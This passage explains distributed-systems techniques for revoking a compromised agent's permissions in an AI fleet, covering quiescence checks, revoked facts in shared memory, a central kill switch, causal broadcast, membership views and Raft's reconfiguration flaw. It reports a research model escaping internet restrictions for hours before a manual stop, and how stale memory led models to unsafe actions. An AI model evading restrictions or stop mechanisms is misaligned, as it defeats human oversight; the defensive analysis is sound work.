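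Matching messages is necessary because separate reports can all be true and still miss a message in transit. Suppose P checks its outgoing queue just before sending a message to R, and R checks its incoming queue just before the message arrives. Both report an empty queue, and neither report includes the message. The protocol therefore gives each message a unique identifier and requires one record of its sending and one of its outcome (accepted by the receiving service, refused by that service's fence, or expired). Counting messages would be less reliable, because one lost message and one duplicate could cancel out.

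The verdict is Quiescent if all the evidence is present and no work remains under the old authority. It is Not-Quiescent if there is proof of remaining work, even if other evidence is missing. If evidence is missing or contradictory and there is no proof of remaining work, the verdict is Indeterminate. Waiting alone never turns an Indeterminate verdict into a Quiescent one, so a network partition can delay certification indefinitely. A service that can neither list its pending work nor block it also leaves the verdict Indeterminate, because an observer cannot tell whether a late payment is still waiting there.

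Quiescence is a stronger result than C5 in one way. If Liu and colleagues' monitor watches P for an hour, it will miss a payment scheduled for the next day. A Quiescent verdict rules out that payment, provided that P and every other relevant service were on the list and enforced their fences. Neither result undoes a payment that P has already accepted.

Zhu and Wang prove that their protocol gives no false Quiescent verdicts if its assumptions hold. They tested it on 17 cases of their own design in a local simulation with no outside services. The simulated service accepted a late action in both cases that used cancellation alone, and again when the ledger had retired the authority but the service had no fence. With both the retirement and the fence in place, the service refused the action, even after a restart. A separate checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that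 they had deliberately altered. These results are good evidence that the software follows the design, but little evidence about whether real payment or queueing services could supply the required reports.

The protocol also depends on a central coordinator, because the process cannot start until the root ledger records the withdrawal. If the ledger is unreachable, R and P could still install fences when they receive A's signed notice, which would stop later requests at those two services. But without an agreed list of the messages already sent, no one could certify that the remaining work was harmless.

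### Revoked facts in shared memory

Agents may also keep information about old permissions in a shared memory, a database that they search for facts relevant to a task. Suppose it still contains the rule that G's approval is enough to deploy new code. Even if R refuses every request from G, B could find the old rule, accept G's approval, and deploy the attacker's code with its own valid permission. R's block on G would not prevent this, because the request comes from B.

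Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems for this problem. Some systems mark an outdated fact as invalid instead of deleting it, to keep the history available. The team stored an old policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and gave the results to a model that had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. In one of the nine scenarios, the old policy allowed a deployment with one reviewer and the new one forbade it. The team ran each of nine models ten times on each scenario.

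None of the five systems enforced the revocation in every case. Some never recorded that the old policy was invalid. Zep labeled it invalid but did not show the label to the application, while Graphiti showed the label but still returned the old policy. Two systems returned the old policy along with its replacement, and ranked the old one higher in every scenario. Models using these two systems chose the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

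Part of the difficulty is that the text reaches the model without its label, so the model receives two conflicting rules and cannot tell which is current. Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks each fact as an agent reads it and withholds those it can identify as revoked. The guard works only if the memory system exposes the label or the returned facts clearly contradict each other. Each agent could run its own copy, so the guard does not need a coordinator, but the fleet must still mark the old rule as invalid.

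### How fast a central stop works

A stop is easier to carry out quickly in a system with a central coordinator. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes one such system, Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in late 2026 for its research on AI models. Every research job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier, which it includes in each request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a stop order, the engine refuses further requests from the job, so the stop does not depend on the job's own software.

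OpenAI says work can continue to progress for up to 35 seconds after a stop order, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The company attributes the delay to cached authorisations, which it uses to handle the volume of requests. R's cached permission for G causes the same kind of delay, but the delay has no known limit if R has lost contact with the fleet.

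The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to stop the job. In September 2026, before OpenAI introduced Control Room, one of its research models reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. A monitoring system raised an alert and a person acknowledged it, but the run continued until someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room, and that a job's process may keep running after the model's output stops. A program the model had already written could presumably keep acting, so halting the output is closer to C4 than to C5.

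Government advice also relies on an operator who can intervene. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is a voluntary US guide, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guide calls for shutdown policies that also cover monitoring failures, and for checks that shutdown mechanisms work before agents restart. The guide's definition of a control incident excludes actions directed by an attacker, so G's compromise alone would not qualify. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of Mitiga objects that the guide's list of things to monitor omits identities, OAuth grants and access tokens. Mitiga sells security services, but the objection matters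 here because a revocation has to change all three.

A central stop system also needs a rule for when it fails. If OpenAI's Control Room goes down, all requests for model output are refused until it recovers, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI already applied this rule to research on its most advanced models and planned to extend it to the rest. The rule is reasonable for experiments that can wait.

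## Causal order: delivering a revocation before the messages that depend on it

A revocation can also fail because another message overtakes it. Suppose A, B and F each keep a copy of the fleet's shared notes, and G reads the notes by asking any of the three. After the alarm, A sends B and F a notice withdrawing G's permission to read. B receives the notice, changes the password for the payment service P because G had the old one, and posts the new password to the notes. The link from A to F is slow, so the password reaches F before the notice. When G asks F for the latest notes, F's records still show that G has permission, so F sends G the notes with the new password.

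Every agent followed its instructions, and B posted the password only because it believed G had lost access. B could have waited for receipts from every agent that keeps a copy, but one unreachable agent would then have prevented it from posting. Causal order lets B post at once. Under this rule, an agent never delivers a message before another message that could have influenced it.

### Which events could have influenced which

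Clocks on different machines disagree, so the times that A and B write on their messages do not reliably show which came first. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order that needs no clocks. Lamport traces the paper to a note by Paul Johnson and Bob Thomas on maintaining duplicate databases, which is close to what A, B and F are doing with the notes. His relation, called happened-before and written →, has three rules:

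1. If a and b are events at the same agent and a comes first, then a → b.
2. If a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, then a → b.
3. If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. In the example, A sent the notice before B received it (rule 2), and B received it before posting the password (rule 1), so A's notice happened before B's post (rule 3). If B had posted the password without hearing from A, directly or through anyone else, the notice and the post would have been concurrent, even if B had posted an hour after the alarm.

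The relation holds whenever one event could have influenced another, even if it didn't. If B had read A's notice and then posted a routine test report, the notice would still have happened before the report.

Lamport also described a logical clock that gives each event a single number. If a → b, then a has the lower number, but a lower number does not prove that a → b. Vector clocks, which Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern developed in the late 1980s, remove this ambiguity by keeping a separate count for each member. One message happened before another exactly when no entry in its vector is larger than the matching entry in the other's and at least one is smaller.

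### Holding a message back

*Lightweight Causal and Atomic Group Multicast* (Birman, Schiper and Stephenson, 1991) describes a causal broadcast protocol, which uses vector clocks to deliver messages to a whole group in causal order. The protocol was part of Isis, a distributed programming toolkit used at several hundred sites. In the basic version, every message goes to every member of one group. Each agent j keeps a vector VT(j) with one entry per member, all starting at zero. Agent j's own entry counts the messages it has sent, and each other entry counts the messages it has delivered from that member.

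1. Before agent i sends a message m, it adds one to its own entry and attaches a copy of its vector, VT(m).
2. When another agent j receives m, it holds the message until both of these conditions are true:
   - VT(m)[i] = VT(j)[i] + 1
   - VT(m)[k] ≤ VT(j)[k] for every member k other than i
3. When j delivers m, it compares VT(m) with its own vector entry by entry and keeps the larger value each time.

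The equation means that m is the next message j should deliver from i. The inequality means that j has already delivered every message from other members that i had delivered before sending m.

In the example, the group's members are A, B and F, and the vectors list their counts in that order. G is not a member, because a member would receive B's post directly.

| Event | Vector on the message | F's vector afterwards |
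|---|---|---|
| A sends the notice | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| B delivers the notice | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| B posts the password | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| The password reaches F, which holds it | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| The notice reaches F, which delivers it | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| F delivers the password | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

When the password reaches F, B's entry passes the test because 1 = 0 + 1. A's entry fails because 1 is greater than 0, so F can infer that B had seen a message from A that F has not delivered. If G asks for the notes at this point, F has no new password to show. Once the notice arrives, F delivers it and stops answering G. F then tests the password again, and both conditions hold.

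Birman and colleagues prove that this works in general. F's entry for A cannot reach 1 until F delivers A's first message, so any message that depends on the notice fails the test until then. F also never waits forever, because only a finite number of messages can precede the one it is holding. This part of the proof assumes that every message eventually arrives unless its sender or recipient fails.

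The protocol helps only if A sends the notice to F. Birman and colleagues extend it to overlapping groups by attaching a vector for each group to every message, and a recipient ignores the vectors of groups it does not belong to. So if A had sent its notice only to a security group that did not include F, F would have delivered the password at once. A therefore has to send each revocation to every agent or service that might act on it.

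### The same problem at Google

Large permission systems have to deal with the same anomaly, known as the "new enemy" problem, in which someone loses access but can still see content added afterwards. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system of that name, which checks permissions for Google services including Drive, Calendar and YouTube. The system stores trillions of access control lists, which record who may do what with each file or other object. ByteByteGo's *How Google Manages Trillions of Authorizations with Zanzibar* explains that the permissions are in Zanzibar while the content is in a separate application, so the two have to coordinate.

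Zanzibar does this with a token called a zookie. When an application saves new content, it asks Zanzibar to check that the author has permission. Zanzibar returns a zookie containing the current time, and the application stores it with the content. When someone later asks to see the content, the application sends the zookie to Zanzibar with the permission check, and Zanzibar must use permissions at least as recent as that time.

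Suppose the fleet uses Zanzibar, and A withdraws G's permission at 10:00:00. Five seconds later, B saves the password and stores a zookie for 10:00:05 with it. If G then asks for the password, a server cannot use a copy of the permissions from 9:59:58, and a newer copy shows that G has lost access. However, G can still read an older note, such as one saved at 9:00, until the server's copy is updated, because the copy from 9:59:58 is recent enough for that note.

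Zookies work because Google can put all changes in one order. According to Aserto, an authorisation software company, Zanzibar keeps its data in Spanner, a Google database that timestamps every update using a common clock called TrueTime. This gives a stronger guarantee than vectors do. If A revoked G's permission and then told B by telephone, the call would carry no vector, but Spanner would still give the revocation an earlier timestamp than B's post.

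A fleet without a central coordinator cannot rely on Spanner's ordering. Spanner runs on many machines, but A's revocation enters the order only when Spanner records it, so the database acts as a single authority. OpenFGA's *What is Google Zanzibar?* presents Zanzibar as the source of the design behind OpenFGA, an open-source permission system. Anyone copying that design still needs something to replace Spanner's ordering.

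### What causal order does not guarantee

Causal order does not determine what happens when G uses a permission while A is revoking it. Suppose G sends a push to R before receiving A's notice. The two messages are concurrent, so R may deliver the push first and carry it out. If R has a backup copy, the backup may deliver the notice first and refuse the push, which leaves the two copies with different code. A compromised G could also make a later push look concurrent by attaching a vector that omits a notice it has received.

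Isis had a second protocol, ABCAST, that delivered concurrent messages to every member in the same order, chosen by a member that held a token. With ABCAST, R and its backup would treat the push the same way, but the token holder might still put the push ahead of the notice. ABCAST was also slower. In tests by Birman and colleagues, sending an empty message to seven recipients and collecting their replies took 55.2 milliseconds with ABCAST and 22.9 with causal broadcast.

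Causal order also doesn't set a deadline. Vectors count messages and contain no times, so F learns that it has missed a notice only when it receives a later message that depends on that notice. If A's notice is delayed and nobody who has seen it writes to F, F can go on showing G the old notes for hours without violating causal order. An attacker who can block F's incoming messages can cause this.

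If A's notice never arrives, F holds back B's password indefinitely, along with every later message that depends on either one. This keeps the password from G, but it can also stop F from receiving work that has nothing to do with G. F can identify the missing message from the vector and ask B for a copy. A's signature would prove that the copy is genuine.

Crashes can destroy every copy of the notice. Isis members kept copies of messages until they knew everyone had received them, and if a sender crashed, the others passed on what they had. But suppose the notice reaches only B, B posts the password, and then A and B both crash. F has received the password but can no longer get the notice that came before it. Under the Isis rules, F discards the password once the group has removed the crashed members. This preserves causal order, but the revocation is lost, and F still lets G read everything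 already in the notes.

Birman and colleagues acknowledge that a member can deliver a message and then crash without anyone else receiving it. They say that only a two-phase delivery protocol, with much higher overhead, would prevent this. That overhead might be acceptable for revocations, which are rare compared with ordinary messages. But B should refuse G as soon as it sees the notice, without waiting for the others to confirm that they have it.

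### Cost and changes of membership

The vectors add little data to each message in a small fleet. In Isis, the ordering data added 40 + 4n bytes to each message in a group of n members, or 68 bytes for seven agents and 4,040 for a thousand. A sender can save space by leaving out entries that have not changed since its last message. In a test with a one-kilobyte message and an empty reply, causal ordering took about 0.23 milliseconds, or 3%, of the 7.86-millisecond round trip. Birman and colleagues ran their tests on a lightly loaded network, so this figure probably includes little time spent waiting for earlier messages. On an unreliable network, that waiting could delay messages far more than the extra bytes do.

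Membership changes are harder because the vector has one entry per member. If all seven agents belong to one group and the fleet removes G, each vector shrinks from seven entries to six. An agent that has made the change cannot directly compare its vector with one from an agent that has not. This mismatch is likely to occur just as the notice revoking G's permissions is in transit.

Isis handled this by numbering the views, which are the successive lists of members, and including the number in each timestamp. Before switching to a new view, the agents stopped sending new broadcasts and passed on any messages that others might lack. Each agent then announced that it had finished, and they all reset their vectors to zero. For the six remaining agents, this takes about 36 messages if everyone writes to everyone, or about 12 if one agent collects the announcements and replies to the group.

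The procedure works only if the agents receive the same sequence of views. In the 1991 version of Isis, a central server supplied the views, although Birman and colleagues outlined a way to do without the server.

### Should the network or the application keep the order?

In *Understanding the Limitations of Causally and Totally Ordered Communication* (1993), David Cheriton and Dale Skeen accept that causal relationships matter but object to enforcing them in the messaging software, as systems like Isis do. That software has access only to messages, whereas the requirements concern the application's data.

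Causal ordering can fail when agents influence each other through hidden channels. Cheriton and Skeen describe a factory where two copies of a control program share a database. One copy records an order to start a job, and the other then records an order to stop it. Each announces its change to the group, but the announcements can arrive in the wrong order because the programs communicated through the database instead of messages. The same could happen to the fleet if A recorded its revocation in a file in R and B read it there. B's password would carry the vector (0, 1, 0), and F would deliver it without waiting for A's notice.

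The happened-before relation can miss ordering constraints that an application needs, even when there is no hidden channel. In an example from securities trading, one server broadcasts the price of an option, and another uses it to calculate a theoretical price. If the option price changes during the calculation, a trader's screen may show the new option price beside a theoretical price based on the old one. The messages carrying these two prices are concurrent, so causal order allows them to arrive in either order. The same could happen in the fleet if B calculates a list of authorised agents while A is withdrawing G's grant. R could receive A's notice first and then B's outdated list, which would restore G's access.

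Cheriton and Skeen also point out that a program may receive a message in the right order and still fail to act on it. An agent could, for example, store a revocation but never enforce it. Happened-before orders messages even when one did not actually influence the other, so agents may delay messages unnecessarily. Cheriton and Skeen expected the memory needed for stored messages to grow roughly with the square of the number of participants, but they argued this informally and gave no measurements.

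They proposed attaching version numbers to the data instead. In the trading systems they had designed, each calculated price recorded the version of the price it was based on, so a program could recognise an outdated result. If B's list recorded the version of the delegation graph it came from, R could reject the list after receiving A's withdrawal.

Kenneth Birman, who led the work on Isis, replied in *A Response to Cheriton and Skeen's Criticism of Causal and Totally Ordered Communication* (Birman, 1994). He called Cheriton and Skeen's account of ordering "distorted and incomplete" and their criticism of Isis unfair. According to MIT CSAIL's (2013) summary, Birman objected that they had considered message ordering in isolation, although Isis combined it with coordinated changes of membership. He thought the network should provide ordering so that application developers would not have to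 work out their own requirements, and he rejected Cheriton and Skeen's assumptions about its overhead. The MIT reading group found the dispute hard to judge without a concrete system. It noted that designers of data stores had mostly chosen speed over strong ordering guarantees, though this does not show who was right about correctness.

For revocation, Cheriton and Skeen have the stronger case, because agents may check a permission long after the messages about it have arrived. Suppose F's disk fails a month later, and F restores the current notes with an old list of permissions that still includes G. Causal broadcast doesn't help, because F delivered both messages correctly the first time and the group may have reset its vectors since. If B had stored a record that the password depended on A's first revocation, F could detect that its list was too old and refuse to show the password. Zanzibar's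 zookies work this way. F also doesn't have to hold back unrelated messages, because it needs to check only the notes that carry such a record.

Birman's concern about developers still applies, because if an agent forgets to add the record, its note is unprotected and nothing would reveal the mistake. The fleet's messaging software should therefore attach the record automatically, using a vector that counts only revocations. Each agent would number its own revocations, so the fleet would not need a common clock or a central database. If B learned of a revocation by reading a file in R, the software would have to update B's vector from that file too. Unlike a zookie, the record would protect B's note only against agents whose revocation B had already learned of.

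## Membership views: removing a crashed or suspected agent

Vector clocks and quorums both depend on a list of members. When the fleet removes G, the other six agents must all make the same change to that list, at a matching point in their messages.

If view 1, the group's first numbered membership list, contains agents A to G and view 2 contains A to F, the switch from view 1 to view 2 is a view change. *Reliable Communication in the Presence of Failures* (Birman and Joseph, 1987) shows why members' lists have to match. In its example, the working member with the lowest number answers each request to a group of servers. Suppose a fleet pays invoices this way and A, the lowest-numbered agent, crashes. If B's list still includes A, B leaves the next invoice to A and nobody pays it. If B has removed only A but C has removed both A and B, then B and C both pay it.

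Agents must agree on the messages they have received as well as on the membership list. Virtual synchrony guarantees that members that move together from one view to the next have delivered the same messages in the earlier view. It is called "virtual" because broadcasts, crashes and recoveries appear to programs to happen at the same moment everywhere, although the real times differ (Birman and Joseph, *Exploiting Virtual Synchrony in Distributed Systems*, 1987).

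Both papers come from the Isis project, and the protocols assume crash faults. This assumption fits the case where the operator responds to A's alarm by cutting the power to G's machine, but it does not fit an attacker.

### A view change step by step

Suppose G has just paid a supplier's invoice and is telling the others when it loses power. The announcement reaches B and C but not A, D, E or F. If each agent simply deleted G from its list, D might pay the invoice again.

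Isis used two protocols to remove a member. One agreed on which machines were working. The other, Gbcast (short for group broadcast), gave the change of view a fixed place among the group's other messages. Combined and slightly simplified, they remove G as follows:

1. Every agent regularly sends the others a "hello" message. When G's messages have been missing for longer than a set time, the others suspect that it has crashed.
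2. The oldest member, here A, acts as view manager. It proposes view 2 to B, C, D, E and F, and all six stop accepting messages directly from G.
3. The agents stop delivering new messages and hold them in a queue.
4. Each agent forwards any message that other members may lack. B and C both send G's announcement to A, D, E and F, which discard the second copy.
5. Each agent acknowledges the change and sends A a list of the messages it has delivered. A merges the lists and sends the result to everyone.
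6. Each agent delivers whatever it still lacks from the merged list, along with any remaining messages from G. It then installs view 2 and turns to the messages in its queue.

All six agents therefore deliver the announcement before they enter view 2, so whichever of them takes over G's invoices knows that this one is paid.

If B and C had also crashed before step 4, the other four would have moved to a view that excluded B, C and G without delivering the announcement. Virtual synchrony would still hold, because all four would have delivered the same messages. Birman and Joseph accept this outcome because, they argue, a group may treat a lost message as never delivered if no evidence to the contrary survives. In the fleet, however, evidence does survive, because P has a record of the payment.

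Isis handled such cases with an operation called flush, which made an agent wait until its earlier broadcasts had reached every working recipient. G could announce that it was about to pay, call flush, and only then contact P. If G crashed after the flush, the others would know to ask P whether the payment had gone through.

A slow agent looks the same as a crashed one, so the group sometimes expels a member that is still working. If the expelled member sends a message, the others discard it and reply "you are dead". The expelled member can then rejoin with a higher incarnation number, which counts how often a member has restarted. Birman and Joseph suggest a long time limit to make such mistakes rare, but the group then takes longer to notice real crashes.

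### Replacing the view manager

The view manager directs the change, but it is not a central coordinator, because another member can complete the change if the manager fails. A member takes over when every older member seems to have crashed. In this respect the 1987 design suits a fleet without a coordinator better than the 1991 version, which got its views from a central server.

The new manager may not know how far the old one got. Suppose A tells C to install view 2 and then crashes before telling anyone else. A sends this instruction only after all the others have acknowledged the proposal, so B must have seen it. B proposes view 2 again, followed by a view 3 that also omits A. C ignores view 2, which it has already installed, and all five survivors go through the same sequence of views.

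If A had crashed earlier, its proposal to remove G might have reached D but not B. B would then propose removing only A, and D would refuse and tell B that G's removal was missing. B would add it and start again.

A and B can also suspect each other and both act as manager. C, D, E and F will not acknowledge two contradictory views, so at least one of A and B is expelled. This safeguard works only if the two proposals have members in common.

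### When the network splits

Suppose a partition separates A, B, C and D from E, F and G. A proposes a view containing A, B, C and D, and E proposes one containing E, F and G. All the agents in each view acknowledge it, so the fleet splits into two groups that each act as the whole fleet. In this condition, called split brain, both groups could spend the same budget.

Birman and Joseph address this by having members stop operating if their view falls below a quorum. If the quorum is a majority, members A, B, C and D continue and the other three stop. The rule cannot guarantee progress, since even a connected majority may fail to agree when message delays have no limit.

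The rule ignores which agents should continue. If G is among the three, the other four can expel it. But if the partition cuts off A, E and F, then B, C, D and G continue with G as a full member, and A's alarm does not reach them. A can still withdraw its own grant to G, but it cannot take away G's vote.

After a view change, majorities are normally counted in the new view, so a fleet that has shrunk to A, B, C and D can continue with three members. This is safe only if members remember what they have agreed to. Suppose D's disk fails, D restores view 1 from a backup, and a new partition leaves it connected only to E, F and G. These four form a majority of view 1, while A, B and C form a majority of view 2. A second fleet can now form because D has lost its record of view 2, which was the only thing preventing this.

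Some systems, such as the early group communication system Transis, let both sides of a partition continue and merge their views afterwards. *Stable and Consistent Membership at Scale with Rapid* (Suresh, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) describes Rapid, a system that continues with the majority. The remaining processes have to leave, and the application chooses whether they wait to rejoin or form a separate group whose history records the split.

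For a fleet, the choice could depend on the action. Nothing goes wrong if both sides refuse G, so neither needs a majority for that. But if both sides can pay suppliers from a shared budget or admit new members, they could make incompatible decisions, so it seems sensible to reserve those actions for the majority.

### How suspicion arises and spreads in large groups

If every member sends a hello message to every other member in each round, seven agents send 42 messages per round and a thousand agents send 999,000. *SWIM* (Das, Gupta and Motivala, 2002) describes a protocol in which the number of messages per member stays roughly constant as the group grows.

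In each period, every member picks one other member and sends it a short test message (a ping). Suppose B pings F and gets no reply. B then asks C to ping F, in case only the link between B and F is bad. If C gets no reply either, B marks F as suspected. Members spread this suspicion by gossip, attaching it to the pings and replies they already send.

F stays on the list while it is under suspicion. If it receives a message that it is suspected, it raises its incarnation number and sends out an "alive" message, which overrides the suspicion. Otherwise, some member's timer runs out, and that member declares F failed. This declaration overrides all earlier messages about F, and every member that receives it deletes F.

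Das and colleagues tested SWIM on groups of up to about 55 computers. Each member sent an average of about two messages per period, whatever the size of the group. Their analysis predicts that some member will notice a crash after an average of e/(e − 1) periods (about 1.6), or about three seconds with the two-second period they used. In another test, they dropped 10% of all packets while 17 processes tried to join one after another. The group settled at 12 members with the suspicion mechanism and at 4 without it. A simpler version, which announced changes by multicast instead of gossip, settled at 2. Even the best version therefore left out five working processes, though the team had used cautious settings and expected other settings to do better.

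SWIM does not provide virtual synchrony, because its members may have different membership lists at the same time. Suresh and colleagues regard systems like SWIM as closer to failure detectors than to membership services. Their system, Rapid, adds agreement on each membership change.

In Rapid, ten observers monitor each process. An observer that can't reach its process broadcasts an alert, which it cannot withdraw, and every member counts the alerts it receives. In the published tests, members treated fewer than three alerts about a process as noise and nine or more as grounds for removal. With three to eight alerts, the process remained undecided. A member waits until no process is undecided, then proposes a single change that removes every process with at least nine alerts.

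The waiting makes it likely that all members propose the same change. If at least three-quarters of them do, the change is final without a leader. Otherwise they fall back on Paxos, an older and slower consensus protocol that needs only a majority. In a fleet of seven, avoiding Paxos takes six identical proposals. If G has crashed, all six remaining agents have to make the same proposal, and one more crash would force them to use Paxos.

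Suresh and colleagues tested Rapid with 1,000 to 2,000 processes on 100 virtual machines. They compared it with Memberlist, a widely used implementation of SWIM, and with ZooKeeper, a central service that can keep membership lists. When ten processes out of 1,000 crashed, Rapid removed them all in one step. With the other two systems, the surviving processes reported several different group sizes during the removal. Rapid reacted about ten seconds later than Memberlist because its observers measured repeatedly before raising an alert.

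The difference was larger when ten processes kept running but lost 80% of their packets in one direction. Rapid removed exactly those ten, ZooKeeper removed only some of them, and Memberlist never stably removed them. Rapid's developers designed it for this kind of failure and also ran the tests, so the comparison probably shows Rapid at its best.

None of these systems would detect that an attacker controls G, because they detect only missing replies and a compromised agent can answer every ping on time. A therefore has to start the removal itself. Gbcast would allow this, since it can announce any change to the group. In SWIM, A could declare that G has failed, and the other members would accept this without checking. G could remove A in the same way, so protocols for Byzantine members require more evidence.

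### Overlapping majorities and a flaw in Raft

In Isis, the view manager waits for every member of the new view. Many later systems wait only for a majority, so that one slow member cannot delay a change. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes one such protocol, Raft. The members elect a leader, which adds entries to a shared log. An entry is committed, and so meant to be permanent, once a majority has stored it. Membership changes are also log entries.

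During a change, members may count majorities from different lists. Suppose the seven-member fleet removes E, F and G in one step. A, B and C have switched to the new list of A to D and form a majority of it. D, E, F and G have not received the change and form a majority of the old list. The two groups have no member in common, so they could commit contradictory entries.

Raft originally handled membership changes with joint consensus, which has two phases. Jepsen's *RethinkDB 2.2.3 Reconfiguration*, a test report on a database that uses the method, explains that the leader first sends its messages to all members of both the old and the new list. During this phase, an entry needs a majority of each list. In the example, that means four of A to G and three of A to D. The group counts by the new list alone only after it has committed the joint arrangement, so two separate groups can't both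 decide at any point.

Ongaro's doctoral dissertation proposed a simpler method that adds or removes one member at a time, but in 2015 he announced that it was flawed. A joint phase had seemed unnecessary because every majority of the old list shares at least one agent with every majority of the new list, as any four of seven old members do with any four of the six who remain. *Notes on Raft's Reconfiguration Bug* (2024) traces the flaw to competing changes, because two new lists made from the same old one can have majorities with no agent in common.

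Suppose a group consists of A, B, C and G:

1. A is the leader and starts to remove C, which is due for maintenance. It stores the new list, {A, B, G}, on its own disk and loses contact before anyone else receives it.
2. B, C and G elect B as leader. B starts to remove G and sends the list {A, B, C} to C. B and C are two of the three members on this list, so the removal of G is committed.
3. A regains contact and stands for election. By its own list it needs two votes from A, B and G. G has not heard of its removal and votes for A.
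4. A becomes leader and replaces the other agents' logs with its own. The committed removal of G disappears.

All four agents followed the protocol, and G's own vote helped to reverse its removal.

Ongaro's fix requires a new leader to commit an ordinary entry before it changes the membership. B would have to store that entry on three of the four members, in this case B, C and G. G's log would then be newer than A's, so under Raft's election rules G would not vote for A. MongoDB, a database with a similar protocol, gets the same result by making each new leader commit the current membership list again before changing it.

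A fleet of seven would not have had this problem on its first change, because the majorities of any two competing lists would still overlap. Removing G leaves six members, and on the next change the majorities may no longer overlap. For example, if one leader removes E while another removes F, then A, B and F are a majority of the first list, and C, D and E are a majority of the second.

Limiting each change to one member is also stricter than necessary. The 2024 notes show that a change is safe if every majority of the old list overlaps with every majority of the new one and older competing changes can no longer take effect. Under these conditions, a fleet of six could expel two members in one step, since any four of the six overlap with any three of the remaining four, but a fleet of seven could not.

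### Expelled from the group but still accepted at R

R and P are not members of the group, so removing G from the view does not stop them from honouring G's permissions. If the attempt to cut G's power failed, G can keep pushing code while the other six agree that it has gone.

One way to close this gap is to use the view number as a fencing token, a number that rises with every change and accompanies every request. The service stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any request with a lower one. Birman and Joseph used the same idea in Isis, where a sender attached its current view number to a message and members rejected the message if the view had changed since. They did this to ensure messages reached the right members, but R could apply the same test to pushes.

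Checking the view number is enough to stop an agent that is merely out of date. For instance, G's machine might freeze during a push, resume after the others have expelled G, and try to finish the push with the number 1. A compromised G would write 2 instead, so R also needs the list of members in view 2, signed by enough members of view 1, and must refuse any agent not on it. Four signatures would be enough if agents only crashed, but R should require five because a compromised G might sign two different lists.

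| Request that reaches R | View number on it | Highest number R holds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G pushes | 1 | 1 | R accepts the push |
| D pushes and attaches the signed list for view 2 | 2 | 1 | R accepts the push and stores the list |
| G pushes again | 1 | 2 | R refuses |
| G pushes and claims to be in view 2 | 2 | 2 | R refuses, because G is not on the list |
| F pushes before it has installed view 2 | 1 | 2 | R refuses until F catches up |

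This method has the advantage that R doesn't depend on a notice from A. Any member's ordinary request can carry the new list, so R learns of the expulsion the next time one of the six sends it a request.

Until that happens, R accepts G as before. An attacker who can block the six agents' traffic to R while leaving G connected can prolong this indefinitely. R also has to keep the view number and member list on disk, or a restart would let G back in. The method also depends on the majority rule. Without it, both sides of a partition could install their own view 2, and R could not tell from the equal numbers which list to follow.

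The fence also does not revoke any authority that G passed on. In the delegation graph, C may push to R only because G authorised it, but C is still a member of view 2, so its requests carry a valid number. R has to determine separately which agents lost their permissions when A withdrew its grant to G.

Readmission is another weakness, because systems designed to handle crashes let removed members rejoin. Isis lets a restarted member return with a new incarnation number, and Rapid gives it a new identifier. If the attacker restarts G and the fleet admits it to view 3, G's requests will pass every test in the table. The fleet has to record that it expelled G for cause and refuse G's key if G tries to rejoin.

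R and P could instead join the group as members. The fleet could then install view 2 only after R had acknowledged it or the other members had expelled R as unreachable. If R lost contact with the majority, it would have to stop serving everyone, including G. But the others might expel R before it detected the lost contact, and until it did, it would still accept G's pushes.

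## Why agreement on membership cannot always be reached

None of the membership protocols described so far guarantees that a view change will finish. A view manager in Isis can lose contact before it completes the change, and so can its replacement. Raft's members can hold one inconclusive election after another. Better engineering makes such failures rarer, but no protocol can rule them out if there is no limit on how long messages may take. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved this in 1985, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*.

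### The theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson

The theorem is about consensus, in which all correct members agree on one proposed value and never change it. Suppose the seven agents have to choose between "keep G" and "remove G", and each starts with an opinion. A consensus protocol has to meet three requirements:

- **Agreement:** no two working agents decide differently.
- **Termination:** every working agent eventually decides.
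- **Validity:** each value is the outcome of at least one possible run, so the protocol can't simply always answer "keep".

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed that no protocol meets all three in every run under these premises:

1. The system is asynchronous, although every message eventually arrives.
2. The protocol is deterministic. An agent's state and the message it receives fully determine what it does next.
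3. One agent may crash.

The proof, which Aspnes sets out in his notes, uses an adversary that chooses the order in which messages arrive. A situation is open (bivalent) if both outcomes are still possible, and settled (univalent) if only one is, even if no agent knows it yet. The adversary tries to keep the situation open forever.

The proof needs an open starting situation, meaning one in which the agents' opinions alone do not settle the outcome. Suppose there were none. By validity, some set of opinions leads to "keep" and another leads to "remove". We can turn the first set into the second by changing one agent's opinion at a time. At some point the outcome switches, so two sets that differ only in one agent's opinion, say D's, lead to opposite outcomes. But if D crashes before sending anything, the other agents receive the same messages in both cases and must reach the same decision.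 This is a contradiction, so at least one starting situation is open.

The adversary also has to deliver every message eventually without settling the outcome. Suppose some message to D would settle the outcome whenever it arrived. Since the outcome is still open, delivery at some moments would lead to "keep" and at others to "remove". There must then be a single event such that delivering the message just before it leads to one outcome and just after it to the other. If that event happens at another agent, such as E, the order makes no difference, because D and E end up in the same states either way. If it happens at D, only D's state depends on the order. If D then fell silent, the others would have to decide without it, and they would decide the same way for either order. Both possibilities contradict the assumption that the message settles the outcome whenever it arrives.

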